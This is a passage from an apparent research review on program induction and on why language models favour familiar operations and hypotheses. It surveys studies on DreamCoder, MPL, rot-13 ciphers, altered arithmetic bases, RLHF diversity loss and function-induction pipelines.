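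The network is meant to narrow the search by ruling out operations that don't suit the problem. But it learns from problems DreamCoder has solved and from random programs built from its own library, so it may give poor guidance on problems unlike those it trained on. The published tests give little evidence of how often this happens, since most test problems came from the same collections as the training problems.

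Researchers have had less success giving language models libraries of the same kind. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined two such systems for mathematics, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, whose developers had reported better accuracy. The systems hardly ever reused the routines they had stored. Further experiments suggested that the improvement came mainly from correcting failed attempts and comparing several answers. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) repeated the analysis of LEGO-Prover with a variety of language models. It again found no direct reuse, and found evidence that the stored routines did not help as a reference for related problems. So a language model's preference for certain operations may have little to do with the library its developers provide.

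### Searching over ways to change a program

People usually write programs by starting with something that partly works and improving it with techniques they know. *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) describes MPL, a system designed to work the same way, and compares it with 389 people on 100 functions that turn one list of numbers into another.

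For each function, a participant saw an input list, typed a guess at the output and then saw the correct answer, eleven times. One function repeats every number, turning [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7], and nearly everyone learned it within three examples. Another returns the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers, and about half the participants never worked it out. Across all 100 functions, participants typed the correct list 52% of the time.

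MPL's language contains ordinary operations, such as taking the first number of a list, and "metaprimitives", which transform a whole program. It can find the repeating function with three of these:

1. It stores the examples as a lookup table, which explains the data but applies to nothing else.
2. It splits each entry into a first step and a remainder. The entry for [1, 3, 9, 7] becomes "1, 1, then whatever the function gives for [3, 9, 7]", the next becomes "3, 3, then whatever the function gives for [9, 7]", and so on.
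3. It lines these entries up and replaces the parts that differ with variables. The result is "write the first number twice, then do the same to the rest of the list".

The prior gives equal weight to the simplicity of the finished program and the simplicity of the steps that produced it. If P_M is the prior probability of the sequence of transformations and P_P that of the resulting program, the combined prior is proportional to

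√(P_M × P_P)

A long program can therefore be fairly probable if a short series of transformations leads to it.

MPL's closest competitor was Fleet, which searches in a similar way but has no metaprimitives. Both systems can express the same programs, so they differ in which programs they reach early. On average, the best program MPL had found after 5,000 steps was more probable than the best one Fleet had found after 5 million. Five thousand steps is also closer to what a person could manage. People took a median of 14.7 seconds to answer, and Rule and colleagues estimate that this leaves time for several thousand steps only if each takes 5 to 10 milliseconds.

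MPL did much worse where its transformations didn't fit. Even with 500,000 steps per example, it never produced a correct output for 12 of the 100 functions. All 12 required recursion, in which a function calls itself on a smaller part of the problem, and for 11 of them MPL had no transformation suited to the pattern. The 12 included reversing a list, adding up its numbers and finding the largest. People were right well over half the time on each of these three. Overall, MPL found recursive solutions to recursive problems in 34% of runs, and non-recursive solutions to the other problems in 97%.

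Another possible cause of some of these failures is MPL's scoring, which gives a candidate partial credit for getting the beginning of an output list right. This helps little when the answer is a single number such as a sum. Rule and colleagues also chose most of the functions to suit the kinds of reasoning MPL can do, so its advantage over Fleet would probably be smaller on an arbitrary set. But the programs MPL missed were all in its hypothesis space, and some describe functions that people find easy.

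### Language models outside their training distribution

A language model can supply the probabilities for a general-purpose language such as Python, which has far too many possible programs to enumerate without guidance. Li and Ellis (2024) tested this in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, when language models were much weaker than they are now. They started with a small set of solved problems, including 50 that used Rule and colleagues' list functions, and had a language model invent many similar programs and inputs. They ran the programs to get the outputs, then fine-tuned (further trained) a code-writing model to produce each program from its input-output examples.

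The fine-tuned model matched or beat specialised search systems in list processing, text editing and drawing with a simulated pen. It almost never produced a correct program on its first attempt. It needed tens or hundreds of attempts, with a checker to discard programs that contradicted the examples. The number of attempts depended little on the program's length or on the probability the model assigned to it before seeing the examples. It depended more on the probability assigned after seeing them, so the model was not simply guessing common programs.

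Accuracy fell when the test problems came from a different source than the training problems. On a demanding set of text-editing problems, a model trained on similar ones solved 76%, while one trained on a simpler collection solved 59%. Li and Ellis then ran their models on unsolved problems of the new kind and added each program that fitted the examples to the seeds for the next round of training. This raised the share of problems solved by about 10 percentage points or more in all three areas, and roughly tripled it for drawings that needed longer programs than those in training.

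Even with practice, the drawing model never solved problems that were very different from the ones it could solve at the start, although a model trained on suitable examples could. The method depends on finding a first solution by chance, and it never found one for these problems. Li and Ellis suggest sampling many more attempts or adding problems of intermediate difficulty as stepping stones.

People outside a company usually don't know what its models were trained on, so they can't easily tell how unfamiliar a test problem is to a model. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Beyond the Training Distribution* by training small models from scratch on arithmetic programs. They listed about 7 million programs with up to six operations and measured the distance between them by both the shape of their graphs and the structure of their code.

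The models solved 13.1% of programs with unfamiliar behaviour on the first attempt, the same as for familiar behaviour. First-attempt success was lower for unfamiliar code structures (13.0%) than for familiar ones (18.8%). With ten attempts per problem, the relative gap was similar (30.5% against 41.6%). Larger models did better on both kinds of structure, but the gap remained. Some of it may arise because Voigt and colleagues held back the structures furthest from the typical one, which may be harder for any model.

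Another experiment by Voigt and colleagues shows the trade-off more directly. They trained one model on programs chosen to cover as many different behaviours as possible, and another on a mixture that varied both behaviour and structure. The first solved 30.5% of test problems drawn in the same way as its training set, but only about 10% of those drawn in other ways. The second solved about 19% regardless of how the problems were drawn. None of these models could reason step by step before answering, as current language models do, so the percentages don't show how well the strongest systems would perform.

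Newer methods also make better use of the programs a language model proposes. The system in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) treats a language model as a prior over Python programs and asks for the correct output on further inputs. On the CodeARC benchmark, it raised accuracy for most of the language models tested, by up to 22 percentage points over the same model working alone as an agent, and in some cases it used about ten fewer examples. A well-chosen input can show which of two candidate programs is wrong, as 1-2-3 did in Wason's puzzle, but the language model still determines which programs are likely to become candidates.

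## Why language models favour familiar operations

The engineers who built DeepCoder or DreamCoder could print out the probability their system gave each operation. A language model's preferences emerge from training, without anyone setting them operation by operation. The model usually learns first to predict text, then to give answers that people rate highly, and then, in most recent models, to solve problems that a program can mark. Any of these stages could make familiar operations more likely, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

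### Learning to predict text

*Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) argues that a language model's accuracy depends on how probable the task, the input and the correct answer are, even when probability should be irrelevant. One of its tests uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message. Yet GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were ordinary sentences and only 13% when they were improbable strings of words.

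McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. A model that looks for the most probable output given an input is looking for the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

Only one message can produce a given rot-13 text, so the probability of that text given any other message is zero, and how probable each message is in ordinary writing shouldn't matter. But a neural network estimates the first probability imprecisely, so several messages remain plausible, and the network chooses between them partly by how probable they are in ordinary writing. In one test, the hidden sentence said that some names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed". Suppose GPT-4 treated the coded letters as 20 times as probable given "chanted" as given "changed", but treated "changed" as 100 times as probable in such a sentence. The odds would then be 5 to 1 in favour of "changed".

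The argument also predicts that models will do badly on rare tasks, because a model with little practice at a task will estimate the first factor badly. People use rot-13 in online forums to hide spoilers, and it is over 100 times as common on the web as rot-12. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and less than 3% for each of the other 22. Given a rot-10 message about a university professor, it answered with "To be or not to be". The probability of the input mattered less. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of probable sentences in rot-13 and 11% of improbable ones, but input probability had little or no effect on most of the other tasks.

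These results differ in strength. McCoy and colleagues showed by experiment that the wording of the answer affects accuracy, because they changed the hidden messages while keeping the cipher the same. Their evidence for the effect of rare tasks is a correlation between a model's accuracy on each shift and how often that shift appears in a large sample of web text. They did not train a model on text in which rot-12 was the common cipher. Voigt and colleagues came closest to that experiment. Their small models did best on the kind of program they had been trained on, so at that scale, at least, training data does determine which problems are easy for a model.

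### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took tasks that models did well and changed one convention in each. For example, they changed addition from base 10 to base 9, where the method is the same except that you carry at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 45 + 36 is 82, because 5 and 6 make one nine and two units, so you write 2 and carry 1.

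GPT-4 got every two-digit addition right in base 10 but only 23.4% right in base 9. When asked to think step by step, it scored 98.2% and 38.6%. It had mostly understood the instruction, since it could name the next number in base 9 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap with a version of Python they invented, which numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. Again working step by step, GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of programs in ordinary Python but only 24.8% in the altered version.

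Difficulty doesn't easily explain GPT-4's addition scores in different bases. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than in base 10, which might make them harder. But GPT-4, answering directly, scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63% in base 16, compared with 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, and hardly anyone uses the other two. As with the ciphers, this is a correlation with how often each base presumably appears in the training text.

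After 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%, so it could carry out a procedure that it seldom got right from the instruction alone. Models that did well on the usual version of a task also tended to do well on the altered one. Wu and colleagues concluded that a model can combine general reasoning with recall of familiar cases.

People do this too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) altered single words in everyday problems about cause and effect to change the right answer. People and language models failed in similar ways, and the errors were very consistent across models. So training on text is one way to acquire such habits, but people seem to acquire similar ones in other ways.

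### How reasoning models do on such tests

Reasoning models, which are newer than GPT-4, write out a long chain of working before they answer, and their developers train them to reach correct answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1, OpenAI's first model of this kind. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters, although it wrote far more working for second letters. But when the team made sorting harder by using only words that start with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. The probability of the answer also still had a large effect. Accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most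 probable.

Rare ciphers soon became easy for at least one reasoning model. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested how well models decode seven-letter strings encoded with each of the 25 possible shifts. The reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, got 98.4% right, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o and 44.2% for Llama 3.1 405B, which are not reasoning models. Even if o3-mini made no mistakes on the three common shifts, it must have got about 98% right on the others. All the correct answers were probable strings, so the test doesn't show whether models still struggle with improbable ones.

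Reasoning models have had more trouble than models without reasoning training on problems that resemble a famous one but differ in a crucial detail. A classic puzzle asks how many rabbits descend from one breeding pair, and the answer follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version in which the pair is "permanently infertile". A model without reasoning training correctly answered that the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model used its extra working to dismiss this reading as trivial, concluded that the rabbits must be "temporarily infertile", and gave the Fibonacci answer.

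Larger collections of altered puzzles show the same pattern. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), every model did significantly worse on puzzles that had been made trivial than on the originals, usually because it reproduced a solution memorised from the web. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered ones. Some of these errors may be excusable, because a reader could reasonably take an odd word in a famous puzzle for a misprint. In the set that includes the rabbit puzzle, altered puzzles that had become ambiguous were given instructions such as "find the simplest valid solution", which were meant to rule this out.

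The tests most similar to Wu and colleagues' altered Python give a model the formal rules of a programming language and then change what some of its symbols mean. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) found that several models used the rules well when these matched the symbols' usual meanings, but their accuracy fell sharply when the rules differed. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) asked models whether a program contained an error, such as division by zero, and which rule it broke. As late as September 2026, models did especially badly when familiar keywords had swapped or obscured meanings.

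Models also struggle with unfamiliar languages that nobody has altered. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested models on 80 programming problems in five obscure languages that are between 340 and 60,000 times rarer than Python on GitHub. Models solved all 80 in mainstream languages, but the best score in an obscure one was 11.2%, and adding worked examples raised scores by just 0.8 percentage points. However, these languages differ from Python in more than rarity, and expert programmers would also find the problems much harder in them. One of the languages, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and another, Whitespace, consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks.

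### Training on human ratings

After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly train it on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from the original model.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this narrows a model's output because people prefer typical text. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. Let π(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and suppose that raters score the answer as

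r(y) = quality(y) + α log π(y)

where α measures how much they favour typical text. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of the training gives each answer a probability proportional to

π(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y) / β)

Among answers of equal quality, only the first factor matters. Training would leave their relative probabilities unchanged if α were zero, but any positive α shifts probability towards the answers that were already more probable. Suppose the original model gives one of two equally good answers 80% of the time and the other 20%, and α is twice β. The odds rise from 4:1 to 4³:1, or 64:1, so the second answer now appears about 1.5% of the time. The same would happen to two equally good hypotheses, one built from familiar operations and one from unusual ones.

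Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in existing ratings. When two answers to the same question were equally correct, raters tended to score the one with the higher probability under a language model as more helpful. This is a correlation, and probable text may also be clearer or better organised. The evidence that the training itself narrows output, whatever the reason, is firmer. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared models before and after RLHF and found that it substantially reduced the variety of their answers.

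Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, which is to ask the model for a distribution of answers. Someone who wants a joke about coffee asks for five jokes with the probability of each and picks one at random. The most typical response to this request is a varied list, rather than the single well-worn joke that is typical when asking for one. In creative writing, the method made output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly. So the training had made unusual answers less likely without removing them from the model. The experiment doesn't show that raters' tastes were the cause, since the same prompt could help with a model that had become narrow for some other reason.

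Current models still tend to agree on their answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in various categories and measured how surprising each answer was, given what the other models said. The average was 1.54 bits for leading American models, about as surprising as an answer the other models give a third of the time. It was 1.59 for models from Chinese labs, 2.33 for small open models, and 2.50 for models that hobbyists had adapted or that developers had tuned to play a persona. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers made the most unusual models always give their most probable answer. These models had much the same first choice as the rest and differed mainly in how often they gave something else. The groups also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't show which stage of training is responsible.

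### Whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made reasoning models possible, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model new solutions or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training by counting how many problems they solved at least once in a given number of attempts. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had enough attempts, often dozens or hundreds.

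Averaging over several problems can produce this crossover. Suppose the original model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. With one attempt at each problem, the expected share of problems solved rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the original model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its expected share is 96%. The trained model also solves A but has only a 2.5% chance of solving B, so its expected share is 51%. One way B's probability could fall is that training seldom gets a chance to reinforce rare correct solutions, as in Zhou's calculation.

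Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, reached the opposite conclusion by training a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. They used a penalty to keep the model close to a reference version of itself, and periodically reset that reference. Their model beat the original across a wide range of k values, and it solved some problems that the original failed on every attempt.

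Both teams compared the same model before and after training, so both results are experimental evidence of what the training did. They are compatible if the effect depends on how the model is trained. The disagreement is partly about whether a solution that a model would find once in a million attempts counts as within its reach. A large k can also overstate the original model's ability, because some of its hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Neither result shows that all reinforcement learning narrows a model, or that none does.

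Some of the narrowing in reasoning models may also come from the common practice of training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's written reasoning. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examined models trained on a mixture of two reasoning styles, one that goes straight to an answer and one that backtracks and checks. Changing the first word of the response, for example to "Let" or "To", could drastically alter the structure, length and accuracy of the reasoning on the same question. This experimental result suggests that a model can commit to a method very early. The paper also found that the choice of method was more strongly associated with irrelevant features of the question's wording than with the structure of the problem, but this finding is only correlational.

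### What models propose without any data

The studies so far mostly measure whether a model gets a known task right. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He (2025) evaluated the hypotheses a model proposes. They asked GPT-4o for patterns that would identify fake hotel reviews, unhealthy online comments, funny Reddit posts, chest X-rays that show pneumonia, and questions about images that lead a model to report objects that aren't there. The model saw either 30 labelled examples or only a description of the task. Each time, it proposed five hypotheses and then used each one to classify new cases.

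The examples made almost no difference. The best of the five hypotheses classified 68.56% of new cases correctly when the model had seen examples and 68.62% when it hadn't. Guessing would have scored about 50%. Two other models gave similar results. When nine people compared pairs of hypotheses for three of the tasks, they slightly preferred the ones written without examples.

Liu and colleagues then swapped the labels, marking genuine reviews as fake and fake ones as genuine. If the model had followed these examples, it would have described the wrong group, and its accuracy on correctly labelled cases should have fallen to about 31%. It fell only to 65.15%, or to 67.49% with a different layout for the examples. In a smaller test on positive and negative sentiment, the model had to name the examples that supported its hypothesis, and it consistently left out the mislabelled ones.

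Because the researchers controlled which examples the model saw, this is experimental evidence that the hypotheses came mostly from the task description. It is less clear that this was a mistake. Someone who knows what a positive review looks like has good reason to doubt labels that contradict that knowledge, and 30 hotel reviews may add little to what a model learned in training. None of the five tasks had a true rule that was known to conflict with the model's prior. The data did help when Liu and colleagues used them to choose between hypotheses. Ranking the proposals by their accuracy on separate cases and asking for improved versions raised average accuracy from about 62% to 67%, whether or not the model had been given examples when proposing them.

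*Widening the Mathematical Search Space with Abstraction‑Encouraging Prompts*, a study presented at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether the wording of a request changes the functions that language models propose. The requests were for functions that turn one number into another. Neural networks use such functions as "activation functions", and a model given that term tends to suggest the standard ones. The study collected 12,000 functions from three language models, using four styles of request that ranged from naming the function's role or a programming framework to fully abstract descriptions. Seemingly minor differences in wording significantly changed the variety of operations and the mathematical character of the functions, which shows that part of the preference depends on the prompt and is not fixed by training. However, a wider range of functions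 is useful only if some of the additional ones are good, and counting operations doesn't test that.

The preference can also be useful. *LLM-ACES* (2026) describes a system that searches for the equations behind a changing physical quantity, using a language model to suggest which operations to search over. It recovered the correct form of the equation for 26 of 30 test systems. Replacing the language model with a simple rule that favoured whichever sets of operations had worked so far raised the number of systems with large prediction errors from four to seven. When the researchers kept the language model but hid its earlier attempts from it, 24% of its suggestions were repeats, and accuracy fell on the most complex systems. In another version, the model had to make all its suggestions at once and wasn't told to vary them. A fifth were repeats, but the system still recovered 26 equations.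 The familiar operations were usually the right ones for these problems, so this repetition wasted some of the search but didn't reduce the number of equations recovered.

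## What language models propose when given examples of a function

The tasks that Liu, Yu and He used, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, had no known rule behind them, so it was hard to tell when a model's hypothesis was wrong. In function induction, by contrast, a model infers a hidden function from examples of its inputs and outputs. The experimenter knows the function and can check whether the model never proposed it, proposed it but later dropped it, or failed to turn it into a working program.

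### From examples to words to programs

Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Search*, designed a pipeline that later studies adapted. They tested it on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a transformation that the solver must apply to a new grid. The pipeline works as follows:

1. GPT-4 looks at the examples and proposes 64 rules in ordinary English.
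2. It condenses the 64 rules into eight.
3. It writes eight Python programs for each of the eight rules.
4. The computer runs the programs on the examples. If one reproduces them all, the pipeline uses it on the new grid.
5. If none does, GPT-4 sees what went wrong and revises its programs, up to three times. The pipeline then uses whichever program fits the most examples.

These results are dated, since GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, but they show where a pipeline like this fails. GPT-4 solved 17 of 100 puzzles by answering directly, 23 by writing programs without first stating a rule, and 30 with the whole pipeline. Stating a rule without writing a program hardly helped. Even when people had written the rules, GPT-4 solved only 19 puzzles that way.

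GPT-4 proposed a correct rule for 49 of the 100 puzzles. When a person picked out those correct rules, GPT-4 turned 33 of them into programs that solved the puzzle and failed on the other 16. When given a human-written rule for every puzzle, it solved 45, only 12 more. So it probably couldn't write working programs for most of the 51 puzzles where it had found no correct rule, even when given one.

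*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) sounds more enthusiastic, calling language models "phenomenal hypothesis proposers". It tested them in a similar loop of proposing, selecting and refining rules, where an interpreter built for each kind of task filtered out the bad ones. A generator can look excellent in such a system as long as one of its proposals is right, but it is harder to know what happens when none of them is.

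### Where the right rule goes missing

In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran the same pipeline with GPT-4o on the 100 list functions that Rule and colleagues had given to people. As in that study, the model made eleven predictions per function, seeing one more example each time. Five runs gave 5,500 trials. Another call to a language model compared each proposed rule with the true one.

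A correct rule appeared among the 64 proposals in 46.4% of trials, and among the eight summaries in 34.5%. The summariser therefore lost the correct rule in about a quarter of the trials where one had been proposed, and it never recovered a rule that the generator had missed. It had to sort the proposals into eight groups and combine each group into a single rule, which could easily merge a correct rule with similar wrong ones.

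| Correct rule among the 64 proposals | Correct rule among the 8 summaries | Share of trials | A program got the new case right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 34.5% | 95.9% |
| Yes | No | 12% | 75.3% |
| No | No | 54% | 37.0% |

These numbers explain why Parab and colleagues call the generator the bottleneck. A perfect summariser would move the middle row's trials into the top row, raising the overall success rate by only about 2.5 percentage points (12% of 20.6). If the generator were perfect too, the bottom row's trials would also move to the top, adding about another 32 points. The 32-point estimate assumes that, given a description, the model could program the functions it had failed to describe as easily as the others. The human-written rules for ARC suggest that it often couldn't, so the estimate is optimistic.

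The generator also made its first prediction for each function, one trial in eleven, before seeing any examples. Excluding those trials would raise its success rate to at most about 51%.

Revising the programs mostly fixed coding errors without changing the underlying hypothesis. Only 4.3% of wrong rules led, after revision, to a program that fitted all the examples. Failed trials used an average of 136 revisions, compared with about 50 for successful ones.

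Even in trials where nobody had stated the right rule, programs got the new case right 37% of the time. One reason is that the model saw the examples again when it wrote the programs and was told only that it "may want to use" the proposed rule, so it could ignore a bad rule or take a useful hint from one that was half right.

Much of this success was luck, however. Each trial tested programs on a single new case, and a trial counted as a success if any of the equally good programs passed. For example, if the true rule is "remove repeated numbers", a program that returns every list unchanged will pass when the new list has no repeats. Of the 1,092 successes without a correct rule, 793 came from programs that had failed at least one of the examples they were meant to fit. A model judged that, across all trials, 45.4% of the programs that passed the test did not match the true rule. Its judgments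 could be wrong, and it may have rejected some correct rules because of their wording.

Fitting the examples was also much weaker evidence when the generator had missed the rule. When the right rule was among the summaries and a program fitted every example, the program was correct on the new case 98% of the time. When the generator had missed the rule, the figure was 29%, or at most 55% excluding trials that had no examples to fit. Someone who knew only that a program had passed every check could not tell whether the generator had found the rule.

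### Sixty-four proposals, far fewer ideas

If the right rule is missing from 64 proposals, the model probably proposes it very rarely. Many of its proposals are also duplicates. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, looked at list functions that GPT-4o-mini had failed to solve, and counted programs as the same if they gave the same outputs. On average, 8 proposals contained 2.92 different programs, and 32 contained 7.89.

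The usual way to get more variety is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token (a word or part of a word). At temperature T, a token that would normally have probability p gets a probability proportional to

p^(1/T)

At a temperature of 2, a model samples each token in proportion to the square root of its probability. SQRT Sampling also takes a square root, but only once, of the probability of a whole program. Temperature affects every token, including those where only one choice makes sense. Suppose a hypothesis has 50 tokens, each with a 1% chance of being nonsensical at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 2 raises that chance to about 9%, which reduces the chance of a hypothesis with no nonsensical tokens from 61% to less than 1%.

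In experiments by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose with temperature up to 1.0 and then stopped rising. At temperatures of 1.67 and above, many of its responses no longer contained a readable program. Excluding the least probable tokens at each step prevented this, but the proposals were then no more varied than at 1.33.

Their alternative, Mixture of Concepts, asks the model to list several different concepts that might help, then to write one hypothesis for each. In one problem, the hidden function returned the length of a list. The first concept, "arithmetic operations", led the model to propose half the sum of the numbers. The fourth, "counting or length-based operations", led it to the right answer. Like Zhang and colleagues' request for five jokes at once, the method relies on the fact that a model tends not to repeat itself within a list.

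With eight hypotheses per problem, listing concepts raised average accuracy on four sets of problems by 3.3 percentage points (for GPT-4o, from 47.6% to 50.9%) to 5.0 points (for Llama 3.1 70B, from 39.6% to 44.6%). The gain seems to have come from more varied hypotheses rather than better reasoning, because listing concepts gave no consistent benefit when Lee and colleagues had the model write a single hypothesis with the randomness switched off.

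Listing concepts gave a modest gain because it made the proposals only slightly more varied, raising GPT-4o's distinct hypotheses from 4.12 to 4.71 out of eight. The same model produces the concepts and the hypotheses, so a kind of rule it seldom proposes may also be missing from the list. On list functions, GPT-4o reached 47% with plain sampling and 53% with listing concepts. Revising hypotheses after a failure did about as well, at 52%, but it made the weaker GPT-4o-mini slightly worse than plain sampling.

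### More examples, or chosen ones

More data might help a model that keeps proposing the same wrong rules. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, tested this on three kinds of hidden function:

- programs that work on lists of numbers
- formal languages, which are rules about which strings of letters are allowed, such as "some number of As followed by the same number of Bs"
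- equations from economics for how much a person values a basket of goods, where the task was to find the numbers in the equation

GPT-4o saw 2 to 100 random examples and then described the program or language. A second model scored the description against the correct answer. For the equations, the team measured how far GPT-4o's numbers were from the correct ones.

With very few examples, GPT-4o did better on programs and languages than algorithms that approximate ideal Bayesian inference, presumably because it had useful expectations about what such rules look like. But its performance peaked at about ten examples, while the Bayesian algorithms kept improving. The comparison somewhat favors the algorithms, because their designers had given each one a hypothesis space suited to its task. Still, their continued improvement shows that the later examples contained information that GPT-4o failed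 to use.

GPT-4o did better when it could choose what to ask. It started with ten random examples and then chose up to 50 queries of its own, and its scores improved steadily on all three kinds of function. Most of the evidence suggests that this was not because it chose informative queries. The Bayesian algorithms did not do consistently better with the same data than with random examples. GPT-4o itself did worse when given its earlier queries and answers as a finished list than when it had asked the questions one at a time. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, gained little or nothing from GPT-4o's queries, although it did gain from making its own.

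Geng and colleagues conclude that a query is most useful to the model whose current hypothesis it tests. But some of the benefit of choosing queries may come from analysing the data in stages. GPT-4o stopped after every five queries to write an analysis, which the finished list did not include. On programs, GPT-4o scored 50.8 with this analysis and 43.4 when it made queries without writing anything.

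The researchers also had experts examine 20 of the worst answers for each kind of function. For programs, 17 of the 20 were too complicated, because GPT-4o had read elaborate patterns into the data. For equations, 16 of the 20 neglected the data or drew vague conclusions from it. Preferring familiar operations is therefore different from preferring simple rules, since a model can combine familiar operations into needlessly complicated rules.

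### Explanations that fit but are not the simplest

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested the preference for simplicity directly. In their benchmark, INABHYD, a model reads about imaginary categories and must propose hypotheses that explain some observations. Suppose every sorple is a dropant and every dropant is a gomper. David and Brian are sorples, Angela is a gomper, and all three are rainy. The single hypothesis "Every gomper is rainy" explains all three observations. Explaining them with "Every dropant is rainy" also requires a second hypothesis, "Angela is rainy."

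An answer is weakly correct if it explains all the observations, and strongly correct only if it matches the simplest explanation. Sun and Saparov also give a score for quality. If an answer explains the observations, its score is

(average number of uses per proposed hypothesis) / (average number of uses per hypothesis in the simplest explanation)

where a use is one appearance in the derivation of an observation. The rule about gompers has three uses. In the alternative answer, the rule about dropants has two uses and the statement about Angela has one, for an average of 1.5. The alternative therefore scores 1.5/3, or 0.5.

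Models usually found the simplest answer when there was one fact to infer and a single level of categories. Problems with several missing facts were much harder. Adding a second level cut accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for nearly every model, although the average number of facts to infer rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. The reasoning models GPT-5.4 and o3 did much better than Llama 3 70B. On small problems, their explanations nearly always fitted but were less often the simplest. As the problems grew, the share that were the simplest fell faster than the share that fitted.

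Some of the answers that lost marks may be defensible. "Every dropant is rainy" is a narrower claim than "every gomper is rainy", and a cautious reasoner might prefer it because three observations are weak support for a general law. Caution doesn't justify other common errors, such as getting a relationship backwards ("all mammals are cats") or inventing a category that the problem never mentioned.

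### "Or" comes to mind before "and"

The blicket machine offers a simpler choice between an "or" rule, where any one blicket lights it up, and an "and" rule, where all of them must be present. Adults favour "or" rules more than young children do. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the task into a text game in which a model puts objects on the machine or takes them off, observes the light, and finally names the blickets. Across a range of models and prompts, performance was worse with "and" rules, especially with eight objects instead of four.

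To test whether an "and" rule is harder to discover, the researchers built an ideal searcher that always took the most informative next step. It solved both kinds of problem every time, in a similar number of steps. This makes sense because the rules are mirror images. Under "or", you can start with an empty machine and add objects one at a time, and each blicket will turn the light on, while under "and", you can start with every object on the machine and remove them one at a time, and each blicket will turn the light off. A searcher that habitually starts with single objects will learn much faster under an "or" rule.

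Models might therefore fail because they explore badly, or because they draw the wrong conclusion from good data. To find out, GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models the ideal searcher's observations. All the models improved on "and" problems, so poor exploration had caused some of their errors. But most still made mistakes, and GPT-4o still did worse with "and" than with "or".

A strong prior can't explain this remaining gap, because the ideal searcher's data rule out every hypothesis but one, however plausible the others initially seemed. GPT-4o must either have failed to consider the right hypothesis or failed to eliminate the wrong ones.

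The proposed remedy deals with both problems. The model first writes out a set of different hypotheses, and the method gives them all equal weight. It then prompts the model to choose actions that should eliminate as many as possible, and to cross off those that the results contradict. With equal weights, a test that cuts the number of hypotheses from N to M provides

log₂(N / M)

bits of information. Four objects and two kinds of rule give 32 hypotheses, so even a perfect series of tests needs five yes-or-no answers to get down to one. The method significantly reduced the preference for "or". It suits this task because a model can write down most of the possible hypotheses. Nobody could list all the functions that turn one list into another, and a rule that never reaches the list can't benefit from equal weighting.

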